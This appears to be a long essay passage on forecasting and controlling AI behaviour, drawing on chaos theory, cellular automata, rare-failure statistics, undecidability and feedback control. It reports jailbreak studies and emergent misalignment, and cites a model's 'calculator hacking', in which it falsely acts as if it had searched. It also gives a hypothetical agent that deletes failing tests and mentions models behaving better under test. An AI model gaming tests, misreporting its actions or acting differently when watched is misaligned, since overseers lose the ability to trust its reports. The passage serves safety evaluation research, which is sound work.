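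Some newer results also show average scores that vary little between runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), runs with three different seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of benchmarks. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) changed only the data for the last tenth of a run and got averages of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, which fits the finding that late changes matter less. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across eight seeds, and still varied substantially when the data order was fixed. Larger models may be less sensitive to the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of larger models grew more alike again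 late in training, while those of the smallest models never did.

The most informative comparison for safety is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same safety training to billion-parameter models that had been pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They then measured how often each model refused each of 3,212 harmful requests worded to get round that training, and correlated these refusal rates for each pair of models.

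| How the two models are related | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, safety training in a different order | 0.984 |
| Same data and seed, pretrained separately | 0.844 |
| Same data, different seeds | 0.811 |
| Different data and different runs | 0.779 |

(The second row comes from a single dataset, for which the figure in the third row was 0.814.)

Two of the runs behind the second row used the same code, data, seed and type of hardware, and differed only by tiny variations in the GPUs' arithmetic. Their models' refusals correlated at only 0.851. Rounding errors during pretraining changed which requests a model refused almost as much as a new seed did.

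The overall refusal rate was easier to predict. The choice of data explained about half the variation between models, and the pretraining run explained about a third. A single model's rate typically differed from the average for models trained on the same data by 3.4 percentage points.

Changing the seed in later training has had mixed effects. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with two seeds. Between them, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the rate of refusals of harmless requests by up to 8. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. This misalignment appeared consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models.

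Developers can test a finished model before releasing it, so sensitive training does not by itself make that model hard to control. But sensitive training limits what developers can learn from those tests about the next model. If a developer repeats the pretraining, even with the same data and seed, the new model needs its own safety tests.

### Players who learn from each other

Interaction can produce chaos even when every participant follows a simple rule. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed this for rock-paper-scissors. Each player has a probability xᵢ of making move i and learns by reinforcement:

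dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ·(payoff of move i − player's average payoff)

Each player's payoff depends on the opponent's current probabilities. If one player favours rock, the other does better with paper and plays it more often, and the first then does better with scissors. At the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both play each move a third of the time. The learners move around this point without settling on it.

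In the researchers' version, the first player gains ε from a tie and the second loses ε. When ε is 0, the motion is regular. The table gives the largest Lyapunov exponent for five starting points. In all five, the first player begins with 50 per cent rock, and the second begins with 50 per cent rock and 25 per cent each of paper and scissors.

| First player's initial share of paper | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
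|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

(The values of 0.001 are numerical error, since the true exponent is zero when ε = 0.)

An exponent of 0.049 means that a small difference doubles about every 14 units of time. The same game is therefore chaotic from one starting point and regular from another, so the rules alone are not enough to predict which behaviour will occur. The long-run score is still easy to predict, because on every path the first player earns the equilibrium payoff of ε/3 per round on average. However, the payoff varies more around that average than it would at equilibrium.

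Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved that chaos arises when players adjust in steps, even in Matching Pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. Each player favours the moves that would have earned most so far. They considered a small cloud of starting points, each recording the players' accumulated payoffs, and showed that the cloud's volume grows exponentially. The volume would stay constant if the players adjusted continuously, so the growth comes from the finite steps, much as overshooting does in gradient descent.

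The players' average behaviour over time still approaches the equilibrium. Cheung and Piliouras warn that such averages can mislead, as when two competing political parties are moderate on average but swing between extremes.

Chaos can also make the typical outcome worse. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a large population choosing repeatedly between two options that become more costly as more people use them. When the options' costs differ and people adapt fast enough, their choices become chaotic. The average number choosing each option still converges to its equilibrium value, but the average cost per person rises.

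An example with two identical roads shows how both can be true. Suppose the travel time on each road, in hours, equals the share of drivers using it. With an even split, everyone drives for half an hour. If the split alternates between 70–30 and 30–70, each road still carries half the drivers on average, but the average journey takes 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 hours, because more people are on each road when it is slow.

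Larger groups may be less likely to reach stable behaviour. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied randomly generated games with many possible moves and found that the range of settings in which learning reaches a stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. All these results concern players who update numerical strategies by a fixed rule. Language-model agents usually keep their parameters fixed while they work and adapt through the text they read, so the proofs do not directly apply to them.

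### Disturbing a group of language models

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents debate policy questions for 20 rounds, choosing among three options. In one experiment, all five agents used the same 7-billion-parameter model with deterministic inference, so exact reruns were identical. They then reworded or reformatted each question without changing its meaning. The committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. When the agents judged independently instead of debating, the decision was often less sensitive to wording, which suggests that debate amplified the differences. Letting agents see only the last 3 arguments instead of 15 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested.

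The researchers do not claim to have proved chaos, and the growth they measured was modest. They repeatedly gave committees of commercial models one health-policy question, without rewording it, and estimated exponents of 0.022 to 0.095 per round, depending on the committee's design. At those rates, differences would grow by a factor of between 1.5 and 5 over the 17 rounds between the first and last measurements, which is too little to distinguish exponential growth from a steady drift.

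In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), the researchers nudged one agent's internal state at a single token. Where two tokens were nearly tied, the text changed within ten tokens in 11.8 per cent of trials. Where one token was well ahead, it changed in none of 2,560 trials. This supports the idea that the text can branch at near ties. The researchers ran 15 of the altered debates to the end. All 15 still differed in wording, but only 3 ended in a different decision. Because the researchers chose debates that had already changed, 3 in 15 is not an estimate of how often a random disturbance would alter a decision.

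Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested a larger change. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Describing the same strategic persona in a different format cut cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents from 98 to 23 per cent. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the same change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by only 27 percentage points on average. Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2.

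In this experiment, rewriting a persona changed the typical outcome as well as the individual games. Someone who measures a group's cooperation rate with one set of instructions therefore cannot assume the rate will hold after an apparently harmless edit. This forecasting problem is different from sensitive dependence, which the experiment does not test because a rewritten persona is not a tiny disturbance.

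There is still little evidence on groups of agents. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes butterfly effects at the collective level as "underexplored". The committee experiments come from overlapping teams and mainly use small models, and none of the three studies ran its agents for more than 20 rounds. The experiments show that interaction can amplify differences, but they are weak evidence about agents that work together for weeks.

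### Horizons that come from outside

If an AI agent routes ships around storms, nobody can forecast its exact routes further ahead than they can forecast the storms. This limit comes from the weather, so it holds whether or not the agent itself is chaotic or irreducible, and it also applied to human dispatchers.

Market participants may themselves reduce how far ahead prices can be predicted. Sato and colleagues point out that an opponent who can extrapolate a regular pattern in a player's learning will profit from it. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos, where nobody can gain by forecasting the others. If that holds for markets, better trading agents would not make prices easier to predict. A large trade, unlike a ship's route, also changes the conditions the agent responds to next.

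A developer can separate the agent's own sensitivity from the market's by replaying a day of recorded prices to copies of the agent, with tiny changes to the prices in some runs. If the copies make nearly the same trades, most of the unpredictability comes from the market. If their trades diverge, the agent is adding some of its own. But recorded prices do not react to the copies' trades, so the developer also needs a simulated market to test whether the market's reaction makes the differences grow.

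## Choosing what to predict: exact outputs, rates or guarantees

The owner of a trading agent rarely needs to know each trade in advance. She may want an aggregate, such as the agent's earnings over a year, a rate, such as how often it breaks a trading rule, or a guarantee that it can never spend more than its budget. Each of these can be possible even when individual trades are unpredictable, but aggregates, rates and guarantees fail in different ways.

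### Weather and climate

We can predict that Paris will be warmer next July than next January, but not whether it will rain there on 14 July. Weather is the state of the atmosphere at one moment, and depends on its exact state shortly before. Climate is the statistics of weather over many years, and depends mainly on sunlight, the oceans and the composition of the air, which change slowly or on a known schedule. A small error in today's wind measurements can ruin a forecast for one day next month, but hardly affects a prediction of the average weather over thirty Julys.

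Lorenz's three equations behave in the same way. Beyond the prediction horizon, nobody can say which way the simulated fluid will be turning. But reversing the signs of X and Y leaves the equations unchanged, so neither direction is more likely, and over a long run the fluid turns each way half the time. That split holds only while the conditions stay the same. If ρ, which represents the strength of the heating, is set to 10 instead of 28, the fluid settles into turning one way permanently.

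Averages are often steady because independent variations cancel. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The pressure on the walls is still steady, because it is the sum of countless separate impacts. The average of n independent quantities varies about 1/√n as much as a single one, so the average of a million varies about a thousandth as much. The variations don't cancel when the quantities move together. If a thousand copies of one trading agent all react to the same headline, their average earnings swing about as widely as those of a single copy.

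### Merging cells into blocks

In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried coarse-graining on all 256 of the simplest cellular automata. They cut the row into blocks of N cells and chose a way of turning each block into a single coarse cell. Then they looked for a new automaton that predicts the coarse cells exactly. If A is the original rule, B the new one and P the merging of blocks, the requirement for every starting row x is

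P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x))

Running the original rule for N steps and then merging must give the same result as merging first and running the new rule for one step. Most choices of P fail this test, because two blocks that merge to the same state can evolve into blocks that merge to different states.

Coarse-graining works for Rule 146. Under this rule, a new cell is black when the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001 (1 is black), and the pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks of three and made a coarse cell black only if all three cells in its block were black.

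| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table implies that three black cells in a row can appear only beneath five black cells in a row. A solid black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end in every step, and no other pattern produces a stretch of three or more. A block is solid black exactly when it and the blocks on either side were solid black three steps earlier. This is rule 128 applied to the coarse cells. So a stretch of 1,001 black cells will be 801 cells long after 100 steps, whatever happens in the rest of the row.

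This forecast is exact but leaves out nearly everything that happens. In a random row, only one in 512 groups of nine cells is solid black, so the coarse picture is almost entirely white after its first step. The activity that makes rule 146 look random takes place in shorter stretches, which the coarse description ignores.

Other coarse descriptions keep what a user would want to know. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, a longer paper by Israeli and Goldenfeld, discusses rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic. A black cell is a car, which moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Merging cells in pairs and keeping roughly the number of cars in each pair gives a three-colour automaton that shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams. A traffic planner would have little need to know which individual cells the cars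 occupy.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, or 94 per cent, but they simplified fewer than that. Rule 105, for instance, turns into rule 150, which is about as complicated. With blocks of six cells, rule 110 turns into an automaton with 63 colours, one fewer than the 64 possible blocks. The 16 rules they failed to coarse-grain were rules 30 (whose centre column Wolfram offered prizes for), 45, 106 and 154, and their variants with left and right or black and white swapped.

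The two physicists suspected that these failures came from a lack of computing power. Each possible block of N cells can be labelled black or white, which gives 2 to the power 2ᴺ labellings, or 65,536 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) reached blocks of seven on an ordinary laptop by discarding unworkable labellings early. They found 56 more coarse-grainings between pairs of rules, all with blocks of five or six. They left open how to prove that a list of coarse-grainings is complete.

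Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which coarse descriptions work, and that the observer can choose only among those. These descriptions may not include the feature that matters to someone assessing an AI system. For example, an assessor can easily predict that a chatbot will answer an English question in English, but that doesn't help if they need to know whether the answer will be harmful.

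### Predicting the win without the moves

Some outcomes are predictable because a capable system is aiming at them. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge held that an author cannot write out the thoughts of a character far more intelligent than the author. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's chess example, an amateur cannot predict a world champion's moves but can still be almost certain of losing.

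Chess ratings put numbers on this. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player with an 800-point lead is expected to score 99 per cent of the available points. The formula uses the results of earlier games, not the moves. So even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can predict every decision of a smarter system, people may still be able to predict what those decisions achieve.

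Such a forecast requires knowing what the player is trying to do, that the player is good at it and that the situation allows it. A forecast based on ratings will be wrong if a grandmaster lets a child win, because the grandmaster still has the skill but isn't trying to win. The forecast is also good news only for someone who wants the outcome, and Yudkowsky's fear about advanced AI is a forecast of this kind.

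An AI agent can achieve the outcome a user wants by means the user doesn't want. The rules of chess limit what a player can do to win, but an AI agent often has more freedom. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make all of a program's tests pass. The agent might repair the program, or it might delete the tests that fail. A forecast that no test will fail would be correct either way, so the programmer also needs to limit what the agent may do.

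Training may give a system aims that nobody intended, so developers have to infer its aims largely from its behaviour in tests. How much they can infer depends on how many tests they run and how closely the tests resemble real use.

### What a clean set of tests shows

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. It then passes n tests without a failure with probability

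(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians find the largest failure rate p that is reasonably consistent with n clean tests by setting the probability of a clean result to 5 per cent and solving for p. The answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

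*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. For a service with ten million uses a day, tests that found no failures leave the following possibilities open.

| Tests, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | Failures a day still possible |
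|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Islam and colleagues drew on. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much evidence a clean result on such a set provides. A model that fails once in 100 requests would pass all 520 only about 0.5 per cent of the time, and a model that fails half as often would pass about 7 per cent of the time. The safer model is therefore nearly 14 times as likely to produce a clean result. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the chances of passing are 59 and 77 per cent, so a clean result hardly distinguishes the models. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

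Demonstrating a very small failure rate takes a very large number of trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 in which Littlewood and Strigini showed this, so the difficulty is much older than language models.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a developer writes 100 questions and rewords each 100 times, the 10,000 results may provide little more information than 100 would, because a model that handles one wording well may handle most of the others well too. The paired runs that measure sensitivity to wording show how much information each rewording adds. A model that detects signs of a test may also behave better than it would in real use, and more tests of the same kind would not correct for that.

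Testers can learn more from each attempt by searching for failures than by running a passive benchmark. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that gets harmful output from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as far, if unsafe models failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. The advantage depends on knowing how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models. If it also broke 90 per cent of those, finding nothing would not be evidence of safety. A search also cannot measure how often ordinary users will meet the failure it finds.

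### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Statisticians can estimate the probability of a rare event with importance sampling, in which they make the event more common and then correct the estimate for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this to harmful answers by creating an unsafe version of the model under test. If the unsafe version is a thousand times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth in the estimate. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given request.

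Another method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to study answers that are far too long. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer above some length, and one in ten of those prompts produces an answer above a greater length. If a third stage also gives one in ten, the probability of the longest answers is 1 in 1,000, although no stage had to find anything rarer than 1 in 10. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations of a model. But Eshra and colleagues drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, made by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often people will see the behaviour.

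Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from a small test to a much larger deployment. They observed that a request the model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Even a test that produces no harmful answers can therefore show which requests came closest to getting one, and how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of requests grows.

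For each request with elicitation probability p, they calculated a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the riskiest requests, this score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 gets a harmful answer once in 10⁸ attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 once in 10⁶. The exponent falls from 8 to 6, which is a factor of 0.75. On a straight line, it falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, to 4.5 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last request would get a harmful answer about once in 2,400 attempts, although the test of 1,000 requests would probably have produced no harmful answers.

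The researchers tried this on Claude models, using generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, calculated by multiplying the model's probabilities for its tokens. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

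An error of a factor of ten would be large for most purposes, but it can be acceptable when the alternative is a test that found no failures. However, the extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude, and a service that handles billions of requests would need to extrapolate further. Small risks also add up. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

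Jones and colleagues assumed that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. The forecast depends heavily on this assumption because it relies on the rarest requests, which a change in use can easily replace. Suppose that after release one request in 100,000 comes through a new tool, and the model fails on half of these. At ten million requests a day, this causes 50 failures a day, but the fitted line cannot reflect them because a test of 1,000 older requests contains none from the new tool. Attackers break the assumption more directly by changing their requests until one works. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both problems but did not study them.

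### Checking forecast rates against real use

OpenAI has compared forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the new model's release, in real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with models in the GPT-5 series.

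In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was quite good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. A true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The forecasts were accurate partly because rates changed little between models. For GPT-5.4, assuming the previous model's rates was more accurate than the simulation in 9 of the 20 categories. The simulation was most useful where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it was closer in 8 of those 11 cases.

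The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software around the model. Changes in what users wrote mattered less. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

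These were successive models in one series, used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about a model with substantially new abilities or tools, which people might use differently. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which could still mean up to 50 cases a day in a service with ten million daily messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

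A forecast accurate to within a factor of two or three may be enough to decide whether to release a system if the developer can repair the harm. For irreversible harm, the developer needs an argument that covers inputs nobody has tested.

### Proofs that cover every input

Wolfram's essay on bugs shows how late an error can appear. To add 1 to a binary number, a machine changes the run of 1s at the right-hand end to 0s and the next 0 to 1. Wolfram examined the roughly four billion Turing machines with four internal states and two symbols, and found more than nine million that add 1 correctly. One of the others makes its first mistake at 63.

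The machine that fails at 63 has to carry further for that number than for any smaller one, because 63 is 111111 in binary. Wolfram found that late errors are most likely at numbers that consist entirely of 1s. He could see the cause in a simpler machine, which carries correctly on the way left but writes wrong digits on the way back if the number ends in 111. Testing the first machine on every number from 0 to 62 would reveal no errors, but someone who understood carrying would try 63 early.

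Understanding how a machine works can also lead to a proof. Wolfram had software prove that one two-state machine always gives the right answer. The proof is by induction on the number of 1s at the right-hand end. It shows that the machine handles the simplest case correctly and that, if it handles m such 1s correctly, it also handles m + 1, so a finite argument covers infinitely many inputs.

A proof about a process can be possible even when parts of the process look complicated. Wolfram also examined three-colour cellular automata that turn a block of n cells into a block of 2n. In one of them, the cells form an irregular pattern before they settle, which takes about 9n steps, with variations that look random. From those times alone, nobody could rule out that some large block would make the pattern spread for ever.

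The automaton's rules guarantee that it always comes to rest. The pattern has a white edge, which Wolfram calls a "rind", that either stays where it is or moves left, so the pattern can never expand past it. The pattern could continue for ever inside only if the edge stopped moving, which can happen only if all the activity inside dies out. But the cells inside follow rule 122, under which a row with any black cell is always followed by another such row. So the edge keeps moving left until none of the irregular pattern remains. The proof uses an invariant of the edge, a property that holds at every step, so it doesn't require predicting what the irregular part will look like.

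Wolfram has no such argument for another automaton that looks much the same. It doubled every block correctly up to n = 100,000 and may do so for ever, but he sees no obvious way to be sure. Guarantees often fail like this, with nobody finding a proof of a property that may be true. A guarantee can also be worthless because the proof covers the wrong property or an assumption fails in use. For example, a proof that a program never sends a payment above £100 does not rule out a thousand payments of £99.

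### Undecidability and particular programs

A well-known argument holds that proofs of this kind are impossible for a sufficiently advanced AI. The result Haider cites, that no procedure can decide for every possible AI whether it will ever do harm, comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published a reply the same year, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953.

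Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether that program will ever do something harmful. Take any harmless program Q and write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q stops, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when Q stops, so the checker could tell whether any such Q stops. That would solve the halting problem, which no method can do, so no such checker can exist.

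CSER replies that the theorem is about a procedure that works for all programs, while engineers only need to know about one particular program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict, and researchers have proved that an operating system was implemented correctly. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can settle every mathematical statement.

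Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw this objection. They assume that a superintelligence could run arbitrary programs as part of its work, so checking it would mean checking all of them. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, but this does not cover the many AI agents that now write and run code.

A better answer, which applies to those agents too, is that a system that can run any program can still have provable limits, like the laptop with no printer. Israeli and Goldenfeld note that in rule 110 the pattern 01010 may be present in the starting row but can never appear in a later one, whatever program the automaton is running. One can confirm this from the rule's table in a few minutes. Other questions about rule 110 remain undecidable, so this approach helps only when there is a proof of the particular limit someone needs.

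The theorem also allows a checker that can't decide every case, so long as it approves only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject some harmless ones, and developers would have to rewrite those in a form it could check.

### Building from proved parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI and propose building systems that are safe by construction. Developers would start with a few components that they have proved to have some property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every resulting system would also have the property, and there would be infinitely many such systems.

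The simplest example is that a neural network with a finite number of layers always finishes, because each layer does. For any system that always finishes, someone could in principle check a property by trying every possible input. But an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, far too many to try even for a short paragraph.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering outputs with a separate program, which they call the judge. It examines each output before release, and if it rejects one, the system sends a harmless standard reply instead. The system provably never releases an output the judge would reject, however unpredictable the model is. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

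The guarantee can also fail when an agent acts in a loop. The judge approves outputs one at a time, but the harm may lie in the sequence, as with the thousand payments of £99. The loop may also never end, leaving a judge that waits for the final result with nothing to examine. Melo and colleagues would require the system to stop after a maximum number of steps. That limit makes the properties of the whole run checkable in principle, but it does not ensure that they are good, and the judge would still need to examine the whole run.

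Researchers can prove only a limited amount about the inside of current language models. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) report significant progress in verifying some simpler kinds of neural network. They say that existing methods do not easily extend to language models, which have enormous numbers of possible inputs and outputs, generate text at random and may misbehave only very rarely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

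Their own method searches part of this tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. Because the search may miss some harmful answers, the total is a proven lower bound on the probability of harm for one fixed prompt, as long as the program that labels answers as harmful is right. The bound can prove that a model is more dangerous than its developer hoped, but it cannot prove that the model is safe, even if it is zero.

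The guarantees that are easiest to get for AI agents today therefore concern the ordinary software around the model. For the trading agent, a programmer could prove that the payment program rejects any order that would take total spending above the budget. The limit would then hold whatever the model writes, as long as the agent has no other way to pay and cannot change the payment program. The agent could still make bad trades within the budget, and the owner would have to notice them and correct the agent while it runs.

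## Controlling a chaotic system with feedback

An operator can correct a running system without knowing what it would otherwise have done. Physicists demonstrated this in the 1990s with chaotic systems, whose exact state nobody can forecast for long. Their corrections were often very small.

### Repeating orbits inside chaos

A chaotic system never settles into a cycle by itself, but it contains cycles. The logistic map is chaotic at r = 3.9, but if x is exactly 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.744, it stays there forever. The map would also alternate forever between a pair of values, about 0.359 and 0.897. It contains infinitely many cycles like these, but they are unstable, so a state slightly off a cycle moves away from it. The system keeps passing close to one cycle or another, following it for a few steps and then leaving.

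Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, proposed using these unstable orbits for control. Their method has five steps.

1. Record the system and look for places where it nearly repeats itself. These reveal the orbits. Choose the one on which the system performs best.
2. Estimate from the recording how fast small deviations from that orbit grow.
3. Change an adjustable setting slightly and see how far the next state shifts.
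4. Leave the system alone until it comes near the orbit.
5. On each cycle, measure the deviation and change the setting so that the next state falls back towards the orbit. If this would take a larger change than some fixed limit, return the setting to normal and wait again.

The method doesn't require the system's equations. A recording of one variable can be enough, because its earlier values can stand in for variables that nobody measured.

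When a system has several variables, the controller may not have to correct all of them. *Chaos and Chaos Control in Biology* (Weiss, Garfinkel and colleagues, 1994) compares the task to keeping a ball in the middle of a saddle. The ball tends to roll off sideways, but if it is on the centreline and too far forward or back, it rolls to the middle by itself. So the controller only has to correct the sideways deviation, either by moving the saddle under the ball or by nudging the ball. Ott and colleagues' method corresponds to moving the saddle, because changing a setting shifts the orbit itself.

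### The method on the logistic map

Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, use the logistic map as their introductory example. The adjustable setting is r, normally 3.9, and the target is the fixed point x* ≈ 0.744. The slope of the map there is r(1 − 2x*) = −1.9, so without control a small deviation becomes 1.9 times as large at each step and changes sides. Raising r by Δr raises the next value by x*(1 − x*)·Δr, or about 0.191·Δr. Together,

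next deviation ≈ −1.9·(x − x*) + 0.191·Δr

The controller wants the next deviation to be zero, which gives

Δr ≈ 9.97·(x − x*)

If the controller may change r by at most 0.1, it can act only when x is within about 0.01 of the target. Starting from 0.35, the map passes through 0.887, 0.390, 0.928 and 0.261, and at step 5 it reaches 0.752, which is close enough.

| Step | x without control | x with control | Change in r |
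|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7519 | 0.7519 | +0.0823 |
| 6 | 0.7276 | 0.7430 | −0.0060 |
| 7 | 0.7729 | 0.7436 | −0.00003 |
| 8 | 0.6845 | 0.7436 | 0.0000 |
| 9 | 0.8423 | 0.7436 | 0.0000 |
| 10 | 0.5181 | 0.7436 | 0.0000 |

The first correction misses slightly because the formula treats the map as a straight line near the target. The second correction is less than a tenth as large as the first, and after the third almost no error remains.

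The controller never forecasts more than one step ahead. Once it has stabilized x, though, anyone can forecast that x will be 0.744 at step 400, which would have been impossible before. The claim that control requires prediction is right about that single step, but the long-range predictability here results from the control.

The controller may have to wait a long time before it can start. At r = 3.9 the map moves between about 0.095 and 0.975. If it visited that range evenly, it would come within 0.01 of the target about once in 44 steps. Boccaletti and colleagues show that for maps with one variable the average wait is inversely proportional to the largest correction allowed, so lowering that limit from 0.1 to 0.01 would make the wait about ten times as long. With more variables, the wait usually grows faster as the limit shrinks.

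Small corrections also can hold x constant only at certain values. Holding it at 0.6 would require r to be 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, far below its normal value of 3.9. If r stays within 0.1 of 3.9, x can stay constant only at values between 0.737 and 0.750. But the controller can switch the system to another of the map's own orbits, such as the cycle between 0.359 and 0.897. To do this, it stops correcting, waits until x comes near one of those two values, and then applies corrections calculated for that cycle.

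### Noise and rough estimates

Suppose a random disturbance of up to 0.005 shifts x at every step. Without control, each disturbance would grow until x was far from the target. The controller cancels nearly all of the last disturbance before it can grow, so x stays within about 0.005 of the target and r changes by at most about 0.05.

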